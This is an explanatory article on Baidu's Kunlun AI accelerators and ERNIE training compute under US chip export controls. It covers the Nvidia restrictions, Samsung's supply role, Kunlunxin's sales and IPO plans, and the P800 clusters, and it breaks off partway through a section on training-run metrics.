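# Baidu's Kunlun AI chips and ERNIE training compute under US export controls

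## US chip export rules and Baidu's supply of Nvidia hardware

Baidu is a technology company based in Beijing. It runs a search engine, a cloud computing business and a robotaxi service, and it has developed the ERNIE family of large AI models since 2019. Its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, opened to invited users in March 2023. Recent versions of the underlying model are ERNIE 4.5 (2025), ERNIE 5.0 (late 2025 to early 2026) and ERNIE 5.1 (May 2026).

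Building and running models like ERNIE takes thousands of specialised processors. Baidu has bought them from Nvidia, the American market leader. The United States has restricted Nvidia's sales to China since 2022. Baidu also uses Kunlun chips, which it began designing in-house and which its subsidiary Kunlunxin now designs and sells. How much Baidu needs Kunlun chips depends on how many Nvidia chips it could buy before each restriction took effect.

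### Hardware terms

An accelerator is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic of AI. It sits on a board, so Chinese sources count clusters in "cards". Companies use accelerators to train models and to run the finished models for users, which is called inference. Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and occupies a large group of accelerators for weeks or months. The chips in a training run all need fast links to one another because they must constantly exchange intermediate results. A handful of cards can handle an inference request.

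Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on non-integer numbers it performs per second. Current accelerators reach hundreds of TFLOP/s, or hundreds of trillions of operations per second. The rate depends on the number format. FP16 stores each number in 16 bits and FP8 in 8 bits, so a chip that supports both usually runs about twice as fast in FP8, but with less precision.

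High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory placed right beside the processor so that data arrives in time for its calculations. It matters especially in inference, where the chip rereads the model's parameters for every piece of text it produces. Neither Nvidia nor Kunlunxin owns a chip factory. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others, such as TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea or SMIC in China.

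### From the A100 to the H20: what each rule measured

The restrictions began on August 26, 2022, when the US government told Nvidia by letter that it now needed a licence to export the A100, its main data-centre accelerator, or the forthcoming H100 to China or Russia. According to Nvidia's filing, quoted by Shacknews in *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*, the requirement also covered complete systems containing those chips and future chips of similar speed. Nvidia warned that it could lose up to $400 million in sales (Fortune, 2022).

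Six weeks later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the letter into a general regulation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created a control category, numbered 3A090, for chips that met two conditions at once:

- a total transfer rate to and from other chips of 600 gigabytes per second or more;
- a processing score of 4,800 or more, where the score is the bit length of an operation multiplied by the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second.

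Multiplying by bit length stops a manufacturer from escaping the limit by quoting speed in a different number format. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800. The score uses the highest speed the manufacturer advertises, excluding any gain from skipping zeros. The A100 scores 312 × 16 = 4,992 and has a link of exactly 600 GB/s, so BIS had evidently set the limit just below it. The H100 scores more than three times as much. BIS would review most licence applications with a presumption of denial. The rule also covered chips made abroad with American technology, as Nvidia's are.

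The rules restricted only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could keep selling to China by making chips that met just one. It released the A800 and H800, which kept the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but cut the link speed to 400 GB/s. This was a mild handicap for a buyer like Baidu, because only large training clusters lost some time to communication between chips.

BIS closed that route on October 17, 2023. Its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) explained that the new rule dropped link speed as a test and added "performance density", the processing score divided by the chip's area. A chip now needed a licence if it exceeded either limit. The density test was meant to stop companies from splitting one powerful processor into several small ones that each stayed under 4,800. The rule also applied to any company with headquarters or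 an ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips went, so Baidu could not avoid it by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore. Nvidia (2023) listed the A100, A800, H100 and H800 among the products affected, together with the L40, the L40S and the RTX 4090 gaming card. Buyers expected to have until mid-November, when the rule was due to take effect, but on October 23 the government told Nvidia that the limits on its data-centre chips applied at once, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023).

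Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit the new limits. The full regulation required a licence for chips with a score of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92 per square millimetre. Below those thresholds, exporters had to notify the government if a chip scored at least 2,400, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 scores 2,368 with a density of about 2.9, which puts it below every threshold, though only just below the 2,400 score and 3.2 density used for notification.

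| Chip | FP16 speed (TFLOP/s) | Score | Link (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | US restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | August and October 2022 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | 3.35 | August and October 2022 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | October 2023 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | 3.35 | October 2023 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | April 2025 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | 4.8 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

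The speeds in the table are Nvidia's own figures for the versions used in large servers. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but more memory bandwidth. This makes it poor for training but good for inference, which explains both its popularity in China and the US government's later change of policy on it.

Meanwhile, BIS had moved from controlling finished accelerators to controlling what Chinese designers need to make their own. On December 2, 2024, it put HBM under control. The rule covers memory with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. A stack of HBM3, the generation used in the H100, is far above the limit, delivering around 800 GB/s from roughly 120 square millimetres, or nearly 7 GB/s per square millimetre. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens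 Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) noted that the rule also covers memory made outside the United States if it meets the product and end-user criteria. This was essential because two of the three leading makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. The control applied at once, with a compliance date of December 31 for most provisions, according to the government notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024). Memory already packaged with a processor followed the rules for the processor, so the H20 stayed legal while Kunlunxin and its Chinese competitors lost open access to the same memory sold separately.

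The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its foundry rule in January 2025 because it believed that some designers had misdescribed their chips to the factories making them. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) explains that this left foundries unable to tell whether a chip needed a licence. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre accelerator unless the designer has approved status or a trusted packager or foundry confirms that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. Nvidia's A100, a 2020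 design, has 54 billion. A Chinese company therefore cannot have a competitive training chip made at TSMC or Samsung by misdescribing it.

In the same month, the outgoing Biden administration also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added controls on chips and on the parameters of AI models, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

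On April 15, 2025, Nvidia told investors that the US government now required a licence to export to China the H20 and any other chip with its memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. As before, the government imposed the requirement by letter to the company, without a new regulation. Nvidia expected to write off up to $5.5 billion in inventory and commitments. This was the first time Washington had stopped a chip sale to China because of the chip's memory bandwidth, and therefore because of its usefulness for inference.

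### Washington reopens sales and Beijing holds them back

The H20 ban lasted three months. In July 2025 Nvidia said the US government had promised it licences, and in August President Donald Trump offered to let the sales proceed in return for 15% of the revenue. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in August that the government had not published a regulation to that effect.

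By then, US permission to sell was less valuable than it appeared, because the Chinese government wanted a market for its own chip industry and was obstructing Nvidia's sales. On July 31, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to answer questions about alleged security risks in the H20. In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. In November, Reuters reported that Beijing had ordered state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips.

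The US also approved sales of the H200, on a larger scale, but again few chips arrived. The H200 matches the H100's computing speed and has faster memory. Trump agreed to its sale after meeting President Xi Jinping in 2025, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider applications case by case. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story in Ya Libnan, reports that Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In mid-July, Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) also found that more buyers were getting licenses while deliveries stayed negligible.

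In August Beijing let in the first batches of H200s under its own case-by-case import licences. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), the US allowed each buyer up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland. Reuters reported that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 by November, and that around 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese approval.

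On November 17, 2026, Kress, by then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Sales of these chips were $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 25, and Nvidia forecast none for the next quarter. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) also reported the forecast. The sales figure casts some doubt on the report of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. If Nvidia had sold that many for $2.4 billion, each would have brought in $4,000, but an H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars. At $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips. That agrees much better with deliveries of 10,000 to each of several companies, and it suggests that Nvidia had not yet booked most of the Hong Kong stock as sold, if the stock is as large as reported.

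Renting chips abroad has also become harder. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for comments on cloud providers in October 2023 and acted three years later. Its new rule, in force since November 19, 2026, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the aim is to bring remote access into line with the limits on physical shipment.

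Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined processing score of 12,000,000. Based on the scores in the table, that is about 760 H100s or H200s, or 2,400 A100s. A company can still rent enough chips for experiments and modest inference, but a frontier training run needs far more. Splitting the work between sites does not avoid the threshold if the sites operate as a linked whole. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The same rule withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule, added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and reduced the ways foundries can clear a chip from a designer without approved status.

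### Baidu on US lists

All the rules above apply to Baidu because it is a Chinese company. On June 8, 2026, the Pentagon also added Baidu by name, along with Alibaba and the carmaker BYD, to its Section 1260H list of companies that it considers to support the Chinese military (The Straits Times, *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD of aiding China’s military*, 2026). The list now has 188 names, by the count in Stan's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies* (2026). The Pentagon had released an earlier version months before and then withdrawn it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Pentagon says Alibaba, Baidu and other tech firms aiding China's military*. Baidu called the listing unjustified and said the military neither owns nor controls it (Telecompaper, *Baidu rejects U.S. 'Chinese Military Company' designation as unjustified*).

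The Pentagon's listing of Baidu as a Chinese military-linked company bars it from US defence contracts (HNGN, *Pentagon Lists Alibaba, Baidu, BYD Among Chinese Military-Linked Firms*, 2026), but does not by itself prohibit anyone from selling it chips.

Being added to the Commerce Department's Entity List would be much more serious for Baidu. Suppliers need a licence to deal with a listed company, and in some cases this requirement extends to foreign foundries. In October 2023 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added two Chinese AI chip developers, Biren and Moore Threads, and their subsidiaries. It had listed neither Baidu nor Kunlunxin by the end of 2025, but it amends the list several times a year, so their status in December 2026 needs checking against the current text. A September 2025 BIS rule would extend Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned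 by a listed company, so listing Baidu would also restrict Kunlunxin if Baidu owned a majority of it. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends that rule until January 10, 2027.

### What Baidu bought and how long it expected the stock to last

Baidu has never published a count of its Nvidia chips, so public information about its supply comes from press reports of orders, remarks to investors and one market researcher's estimate.

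The largest known order dates from the summer of 2023, when Nvidia could still legally sell the A800 and H800 to China. The Financial Times reported that August that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had together ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery in 2023, at a cost of $1 billion, and a further $4 billion of Nvidia processors for 2024. It did not give each company's share. The October rule put the 2024 orders at risk, and the Wall Street Journal reported at the end of that month that Nvidia might have to cancel up to $5 billion of Chinese orders.

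Baidu had also begun to hedge by buying chips from Huawei. Reuters reported in November 2023 that Baidu had ordered 1,600 Ascend 910B accelerators in August, before the new rule came out. They were for 200 servers, at a price of about 450 million yuan ($62 million), and Huawei had delivered about 1,000 of them by October. The order was small compared with any plausible Nvidia order, but it is notable because Baidu bought from a domestic competitor while it could still buy from Nvidia and had a chip line of its own.

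On Baidu's earnings call of November 21, 2023, chief executive Robin Li told analysts that the company had enough AI chips in reserve to keep improving ERNIE Bot for another one or two years. He said that less powerful chips could handle inference, but that the restrictions would slow AI development in China in the long run. Because accelerators can be reused, his estimate is best read as the time before the stock would be too small or too old for the next model. That period ended between November 2024 and November 2025.

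The H20 does not seem to have changed Baidu's position much. In February 2025, Reuters reported a rush of Chinese H20 orders and named Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance as buyers, but not Baidu. On Baidu's call in May 2025, a month after the H20 ban, its cloud head, Dou Shen, took a different position from Robin Li's in 2023. He argued that Baidu could build strong applications without the most advanced chips because it controlled everything from the chip to the application, and he described domestic chips and more efficient software as the long-term foundation.

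In the best-known outside estimate, the research firm Omdia put Baidu's 2023 purchases of H100-class chips at about 30,000, compared with 50,000 for Tencent and 150,000 each for Microsoft and Meta. As a Chinese customer, Baidu must have bought mainly H800s. Omdia inferred the figure from server shipments, companies' capital spending and information from suppliers, and nobody outside the firm can calculate its margin of error. The estimate excludes older A100s and A800s and anything bought since 2023.

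The ERNIE 4.5 Technical Report states that Baidu trained its largest ERNIE 4.5 language model on 2,016 H800s, which sets a firm minimum for the company's stock. Omdia's figure of 30,000 is about fifteen times as large. Baidu may have added H200s since then, but the press has named Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance among the approved buyers, not Baidu.

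## The Kunlun chips: design, manufacture and sales

Baidu began building its own accelerators in 2011, eleven years before the first US restrictions on Nvidia's chips. It started with field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure after manufacture. An FPGA is slower than a chip designed for a single job, but a small team can change its design without ordering new chips from a foundry. Ouyang Jian, who led this work and is now Kunlunxin's chief executive, presented an FPGA accelerator for neural networks at the Hot Chips conference in 2014 and a more flexible 256-core version, the XPU, in 2017. Kunlunxin still uses the XPU name for the architecture of its chips.

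### Three generations of chips

Baidu announced the first Kunlun chip in 2018, and Samsung began mass-producing it in early 2020 on its 14 nm process (smaller numbers mean more transistors in the same area). Samsung also packaged the processor with high-bandwidth memory. Kunlun 1 performs up to 260 trillion operations per second on 8-bit whole numbers, a format that suits inference much better than training.

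Kunlun 2 followed in August 2021 on a 7 nm process. Its 8-bit speed barely changed, but its FP16 speed doubled to 128 TFLOP/s, which made it more useful for training. Baidu replaced HBM with GDDR6, the memory found in gaming cards. GDDR6 is cheaper and easier to buy, but Kunlun 2 had only about a quarter of the A100's memory bandwidth.

The third generation, the P800, returned to HBM and is the first Kunlun chip that Baidu has used for large training runs. TechInsights' *Baidu Kunlunxin P800 AI Accelerator Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2026) gives its speed as 345 TFLOP/s in FP16, 2.7 times that of Kunlun 2, and compares it to the A100 and Huawei's Ascend 910B. TechInsights takes chips apart and studies their layout, so the speed is probably Kunlunxin's own rating and not a measurement. By that rating, the P800 is about 10% faster than an A100 and roughly a third as fast as an H800.

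| Chip | Volume production | Process | FP16 speed (TFLOP/s) | 8-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | Memory | US processing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kunlun 1 | 2020 | Samsung 14 nm | 64 | 260 | 16 GB HBM | 2,080 |
| Kunlun 2 | 2021 | 7 nm | 128 | 256 | 32 GB GDDR6 | 2,048 |
| P800 | Probably 2024 | Not confirmed | 345 | Not confirmed | 96 GB HBM | 5,520 |

The scores in the last column follow the US formula of speed multiplied by bit length.

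Published accounts differ on when the P800 came out. The Chinese technology news site 快科技 dates it to 2024 in *百度昆仑芯M100首次展出* (2026), while others give 2025. The 2024 date fits production better, because Baidu switched on a cluster of about 30,000 P800s in April 2025, and manufacturing and packaging that many chips takes several months. Baidu said little about the P800 until it announced its first large clusters in early 2025, so the later date fits the chip's public debut.

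The disagreement over FP8 is harder to settle. 快科技 lists FP8 among the formats the P800 supports, along with FP16 and FP32, but gives a speed only for FP16. In early 2025 Baidu advertised "8-bit inference", which could also mean INT8, the whole-number format of the earlier Kunlun chips. Supporting FP8 may also mean only that the chip stores numbers in FP8 to save memory and converts them to 16 bits for the calculation, which doesn't make its arithmetic faster. If the P800 does calculate in FP8 at the usual double rate, it would reach about 690 TFLOP/s. Until Kunlunxin publishes an FP8 speed, the FP16 figure of 345 TFLOP/s is the safer basis for estimating how much training the chip can do.

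### Overlapping calculation and communication

Large models do not fit on one card, so engineers split each big matrix multiplication across several. Each card holds only part of the result, and the cards must exchange and add up these parts before the next layer can start. On a simple schedule, the matrix hardware sits idle during every exchange.

The P800 has separate hardware units for matrix multiplication and communication, so it can do both at once. Software splits a layer's work into pieces, and the communication unit sends the result of one piece while the matrix unit calculates the next. If a layer takes 10 milliseconds to calculate and its results take 3 to exchange, doing one step after the other takes 13 milliseconds. Splitting the layer into four equal pieces reduces the total to 10.75 milliseconds, because only the last piece's exchange happens after the calculation ends.

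Nvidia's chips can also overlap communication and computation, but the same cores often have to do both jobs. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that when it trained its V3 model, it set aside 20 of the 132 cores on each H800, about 15%, for communication. Separate units avoid taking cores away from computation. In *Qianfan-VL* (2025), a paper on image-and-text models trained entirely on P800s, Baidu's Qianfan Team said "communication-computation fusion" was one of the methods that kept more than 5,000 chips working efficiently on a single task.

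The technique hides an exchange only if there is enough calculation to run alongside it. If the links between cards are so slow that the exchange takes longer than the calculation, the matrix unit has to wait, however well the software schedules the work.

### Samsung's part in the supply

An accelerator is made in two main stages, often by different companies. First a foundry makes the die, the piece of silicon that holds the processor's transistors. Then a packager mounts the die and several stacks of HBM side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very fine wiring, and fixes the assembly to a base that connects to the circuit board. This is called 2.5D packaging. Samsung can do both stages and also makes HBM, so Baidu could buy everything from one supplier, but US pressure on Samsung could then interrupt the supply of dies, packaging and HBM at once.

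Reuters reported in August 2024 that Chinese companies, including Baidu and Huawei, had been stockpiling Samsung's HBM since early that year because they expected US controls. Chinese customers accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024. The US imposed the controls that December. According to industry reports, Samsung also sold Baidu more than three years' supply of logic dies, the processor part of the chip. That estimate assumes a certain rate of use, so the dies will run out sooner if Kunlunxin sells cards faster than planned.

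Reports that Samsung had halted work for Baidu appeared in November 2024, when TSMC stopped making advanced AI chips for many Chinese customers, and again in January 2025, when the US government issued its foundry rule. Both reports can be accurate only if Samsung resumed work in between or if they concerned different things, such as new orders and deliveries. A plan for Samsung to make a later Kunlun chip on its 2 nm process reportedly stalled as well. The foundry rule presumes that a chip is restricted once it has 30 billion transistors, and a competitive accelerator made on that process would have far more.

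The P800's speed may also have been an obstacle. Its processing score of 5,520 is above the US limit of 4,800. Since late 2023, that limit has applied regardless of how fast a chip's links are, so a foreign foundry that uses American technology would normally need a licence to send the finished chip to China. Samsung may have delivered the dies before the limit changed, obtained a licence or classified the chip using a different specification. Neither company has said which.

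Baidu has since stopped publicizing its relationship with Samsung. It presented a five-year Kunlun roadmap without naming a manufacturer, as Chen and Wang noted in *Samsung vanishes from Baidu's AI chip roadmap amid rising geopolitical tensions*. This is only weak evidence that the relationship has ended, because a supplier under American scrutiny might well prefer not to be named.

### What the 2026 teardown found

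The best physical evidence comes from TechInsights, which took P800 cards apart in May 2026. Its *Baidu Kunlunxin P800 AI Accelerator Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2026) describes two versions of the package, a Samsung I-CubeS4 and a Chinese-made version with a silicon interposer. They differ in their interposers, substrates and protective materials, but their pins match, so Kunlunxin can put either on the same board. TechInsights calls this kind of dual sourcing rare.

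A chip packaged in China can contain a die made elsewhere. The packager could have received dies from Samsung, which would fit the reports of a large stock, because Baidu could combine stored dies with stored memory in China without sending anything back to South Korea. Alternatively, a Chinese foundry such as SMIC could have made the dies. That would have taken much more work, because each foundry has its own design rules, and engineers must lay out a chip again and pay for a new set of production masks to move it to another foundry.

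Imported dies are therefore the simpler explanation, but the published findings do not prove that the dies were imported. TechInsights identified a die marked SY4_Q009 in a package numbered P4N529D0000, but it has not publicly named the die's maker or said whether both packages contain the same die. Comparing transistors from the two packages would answer the question, because each foundry's process produces recognisable shapes and dimensions.

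The maker of the memory in the Chinese version is also uncertain. In Samsung's naming, the 4 in I-CubeS4 stands for four HBM stacks, so a 96 GB card would have 24 GB in each. Samsung's HBM2E stacks held 16 GB. Reuters said Chinese companies were mainly buying this older generation in 2024. The P800 may therefore need newer memory than much of what China stockpiled. If so, HBM could run short before the dies do.

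The number of P800s available for ERNIE depends on which explanation is correct. If Samsung made every P800 die and the halt has held, the total supply is fixed, and any chips Baidu sells leave fewer for its own use. If a Chinese foundry now makes the die, the supply can grow.

### The M100, the M300 and later chips

Baidu announced two successors at its Baidu World conference in November 2025. The M100 is for inference, and the M300 is for both training and inference. According to 快科技, Kunlunxin makes the M100 with an entirely Chinese supply chain and aims it at the market for Nvidia's H20, and the chip has slightly less memory than the H20's 96 GB. The comparison is more about the type of customer than measured speed. The H20's arithmetic is slow enough for a Chinese chip to match, but its memory bandwidth of 4 TB/s is harder to match for a company without free access to the latest HBM.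 Kunlunxin has not named the M100's foundry or memory supplier. SMIC is the most likely foundry because it is the main Chinese producer of 7 nm chips.

The M100 was late. In November 2025 Baidu planned to launch it in early 2026, according to a Reuters report in LexisNexis' *China's Baidu unveils new AI processors, supercomputing products*, but Kunlunxin first exhibited the physical chip in July 2026. 东方财富网's *百度明年上市1024卡超节点，称支持五万亿参数模型训练* (2026) reported that Baidu nevertheless said on November 12, 2026 that it had launched the M100 "on schedule". Four days later, in its quarterly results, Baidu said it expected the chip to be ready for mass production by the end of the year, according to 第一财经's *百度昆仑芯M100预计年底前具备量产条件* (2026). Both statements can be true if customers can order the M100 but have so far received only small numbers. The chip is unlikely to have contributed much computing power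 in 2026.

In September 2026 the chip entered a Chinese list of AI chips certified as secure and reliable. The listing makes it easier to sell the chip to government bodies and state companies that are replacing foreign technology.

The M300 is more important for training. Baidu describes it as its flagship and promises improvements in computing speed, memory and links between chips, but has not published any specifications. It originally planned to release the M300 in early 2027 and now says only 2027. Several chips with a new design, the N architecture, are planned for 2028, according to 东方财富网's *百度加快布局推理芯片 昆仑芯M300与天池1024卡超节点计划明年上市* (2026). Robin Li said at the same event that demand for inference had caught up with demand for training and would drive long-term growth in AI chips. This helps explain why Kunlunxin released an inference chip first. 快科技 also mentions a new high-performance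 chip in the P series, meant to compete with Huawei's Ascend 950, but gives no date.

Until the M300 arrives, the P800 remains the main Kunlun chip for training. Baidu's roadmap also includes machines that join many cards so tightly that software can treat them almost as one computer. Baidu plans a 1,024-card version for 2027 and says it will support training models with five trillion parameters.

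The most ambitious item on the 2025 roadmap was a single cluster of one million Kunlun cards by 2030. Kunlunxin shipped about 116,000 cards in 2025. At that rate, it would need more than eight years to make a million, even if every card went to the cluster. Reaching the goal would therefore require a large increase in Chinese production of dies and HBM, neither of which Baidu controls.

### Kunlunxin's sales and planned listing

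Baidu turned its chip team into a separate company, Kunlunxin, in 2021 so that the new company could raise outside money and sell to other firms, including Baidu's competitors. Baidu's main Chinese subsidiary owns 57.67% of Kunlunxin, according to 金融界's *百度称昆仑芯上市推迟传闻不属实，昆仑芯处于保密申报阶段* (2026), but that news item is AI-generated, and the figure needs checking against a company filing. A stake that large would bring Kunlunxin under the suspended US rule on subsidiaries of Entity List companies if Washington revived the rule and listed Baidu.

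The research firm IDC counted about 4 million AI accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025, 快科技 reported. Chinese suppliers shipped 1.65 million of them, or 41%. Huawei led with 812,000, followed by Alibaba's chip unit T-Head with 265,000. Kunlunxin and Cambricon tied for third among the Chinese suppliers at about 116,000 each, which gave Kunlunxin just under 3% of the whole market.

Its reported revenue is hard to reconcile with those shipments. While preparing its listing in December 2025, Kunlunxin projected annual revenue of 3.5 billion yuan, according to KrASIA's *Baidu's Kunlunxin plans Hong Kong IPO* (2025). If that projection was for 2025, it equals about 30,000 yuan ($4,200) for each of the 116,000 cards. Baidu paid Huawei roughly 280,000 yuan for each Ascend 910B in 2023, servers included, and TechInsights considers the P800 comparable in power. Kunlunxin may have sold many cheaper,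 older cards rather than only P800s, charged Baidu a low internal price or booked some sales later, or IDC's estimate may be too high.

Not all of the cards went to Baidu. Outside customers reportedly brought in more than half of Kunlunxin's revenue in 2025. In August 2025, the state-owned operator China Mobile awarded orders worth more than 1 billion yuan for servers with Kunlun chips. The Information reported that Tencent is already a customer and ByteDance is considering the chips, according to a summary by the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). If outside buyers paid the same average price as Baidu, Baidu received fewer than 58,000 cards in 2025, though it could have received more if it paid less per card.

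Baidu's accounts do not show how the business has performed since. On the call for the third quarter of 2026, executives said that AI cloud infrastructure revenue had risen 94% in a year, and that GPU rental, Kunlunxin and model services together made up more than half of it, according to 东方财富网's *百度Q3电话会* (2026). They did not give a separate figure for Kunlunxin. The growth came mainly from GPU rental, where revenue rose 191%.

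Investors' expectations for Kunlunxin have risen much faster than its known sales. Its last funding round valued it at about 21 billion yuan, or $3 billion. By June 2026 it was seeking a valuation of $50 billion in a Hong Kong IPO, according to the same report by The Information, which The Straits Times also relayed in *Baidu’s AI chip unit Kunlunxin targets $64.6 billion Hong Kong IPO* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. The company had reportedly asked investors to buy chips worth three to seven times as much as the shares they wanted. Such orders would raise Kunlunxin's sales when they mattered most to its valuation, and commit more of its output to customers other than Baidu.

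Kunlunxin filed confidentially for the Hong Kong listing in January 2026. In May, according to headlines linked from *昆仑芯IPO推迟？* (可, 2026), it also began the supervised preparation that China requires before a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market. 刘 (2026) reported in *网传昆仑芯IPO推迟 百度否认市场传闻* that on November 3 Baidu denied rumours of a delay and said Kunlunxin was still at the confidential filing stage. This was its last known status as of early December 2026. A public prospectus would normally include audited revenue, sales to Baidu and details of the largest suppliers, which could resolve much of the uncertainty about who makes the P800 and how many Baidu has received.

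## The P800 clusters and the models trained on them

Baidu switched on its first cluster of 10,000 P800s in February 2025, according to Caixin Global (2025). Liang and Li reported in *Baidu expands AI compute power with 3rd-gen Kunlun 10,000-GPU cluster deployment* that the cluster was nearly a year behind schedule. Baidu has since announced a larger cluster, more tightly linked machines and several new models. It linked a particular model to particular chips in only some of these announcements. The best-documented ERNIE run used Nvidia hardware.

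### Thirty thousand cards

On April 25, 2025, Robin Li told Baidu's developer conference that the company had "illuminated" a cluster of 30,000 P800s. Samaa TV and TMTPost's *Baidu Activates Kunlun Chip Cluster Capable of Training DeepSeek-Like AI Models* (2025) both explained that this meant switching the cluster on and preparing it for training. Li did not announce a finished training run. One later report gives the number as 32,000, which equals 4,000 servers of eight cards, so 30,000 may be rounded. Caixin Global lists the April cluster as an expansion, so the total probably includes the 10,000 cards from February.

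Li also said that the cluster could support the training of models like DeepSeek's, with hundreds of billions of parameters, or let a thousand customers fine-tune smaller models at the same time. Both claims describe capacity. The comparison with DeepSeek is plausible in terms of peak speed, because DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, and about 5,900 P800s have the same combined peak speed. But thousands of cards must also exchange data quickly and keep running for weeks, which peak speed doesn't measure. A thousand customers would get 30 cards each on average, which suggests that Baidu meant to rent out part of the cluster.

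Seven months later, the largest P800 training job that Baidu described was much smaller. Dou Shen said in November 2025 that a 5,000-card cluster had trained a multimodal model, which handles images as well as text, and that Baidu was expanding the cluster to more than 10,000 cards to train larger models. According to Yicai Global's *Baidu to Launch Next-Gen AI Chip Next Year*, he also said the P800 already handled the vast majority of Baidu's inference. Many of the cards were therefore probably serving users.

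In May 2026, Shen said Baidu had delivered several 10,000-card clusters since 2025, according to Coinlive, which relayed a report by the Chinese financial news service Jin10. He did not say how many belonged to customers.

### What a supernode gains

An ordinary P800 server holds eight cards. The cards exchange data over fast direct links, while traffic between servers goes through a slower network. A supernode extends the fast links across many servers.

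This helps most with mixture-of-experts models such as ERNIE. Each layer contains many separate blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of them. The experts do not all fit on one card, so tokens have to travel to the right cards and back at every layer. Baidu spread the experts of ERNIE 5.0 across groups of 64 cards. With eight-card servers, each group takes up eight servers, and if the router spreads tokens evenly, seven out of eight transfers cross the slower network. In a supernode of 64 cards or more, the whole group can use the fast links.

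Baidu launched supernodes of 32 and 64 P800s in April 2025. The Tianchi 256, which Shen presented in May 2026, connects 256. According to 金融界, it quadruples the interconnect bandwidth and improves performance by more than 50%. The Tianchi 256 has four times as many cards as the 64-card version, so if Baidu was comparing total bandwidth, each card's links are no faster than before. The performance gain would then come from keeping more of the traffic inside the supernode. A planned Tianchi 512 would double both the card count and the bandwidth, and Baidu intends to use it to train models with a trillion parameters.

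A supernode shortens the time that P800 cards spend waiting for one another, but it does not make their arithmetic any faster. The gain therefore depends on how much time a given model was losing to that waiting.

### Three measures of a training run

Baidu has described its training runs with three different percentages.

**Effective training time** is the share of a training run that the cluster spends making progress on the model. Among thousands of cards, some fail during any long run. The job stops, operators replace the faulty server, and training resumes from the last saved copy of the model, so the cluster repeats any work done since that save. At 97%, a 30-day run loses about 22 hours to these interruptions.

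**Scaling efficiency** is the actual speed-up from adding cards, divided by the ideal speed-up. If 1,000 cards process 1 million tokens per second and 10,000 cards process 8.5 million, the efficiency is 85%. High efficiency is easier to reach when the smaller cluster already wastes much of its computing time than when it runs near its limit.

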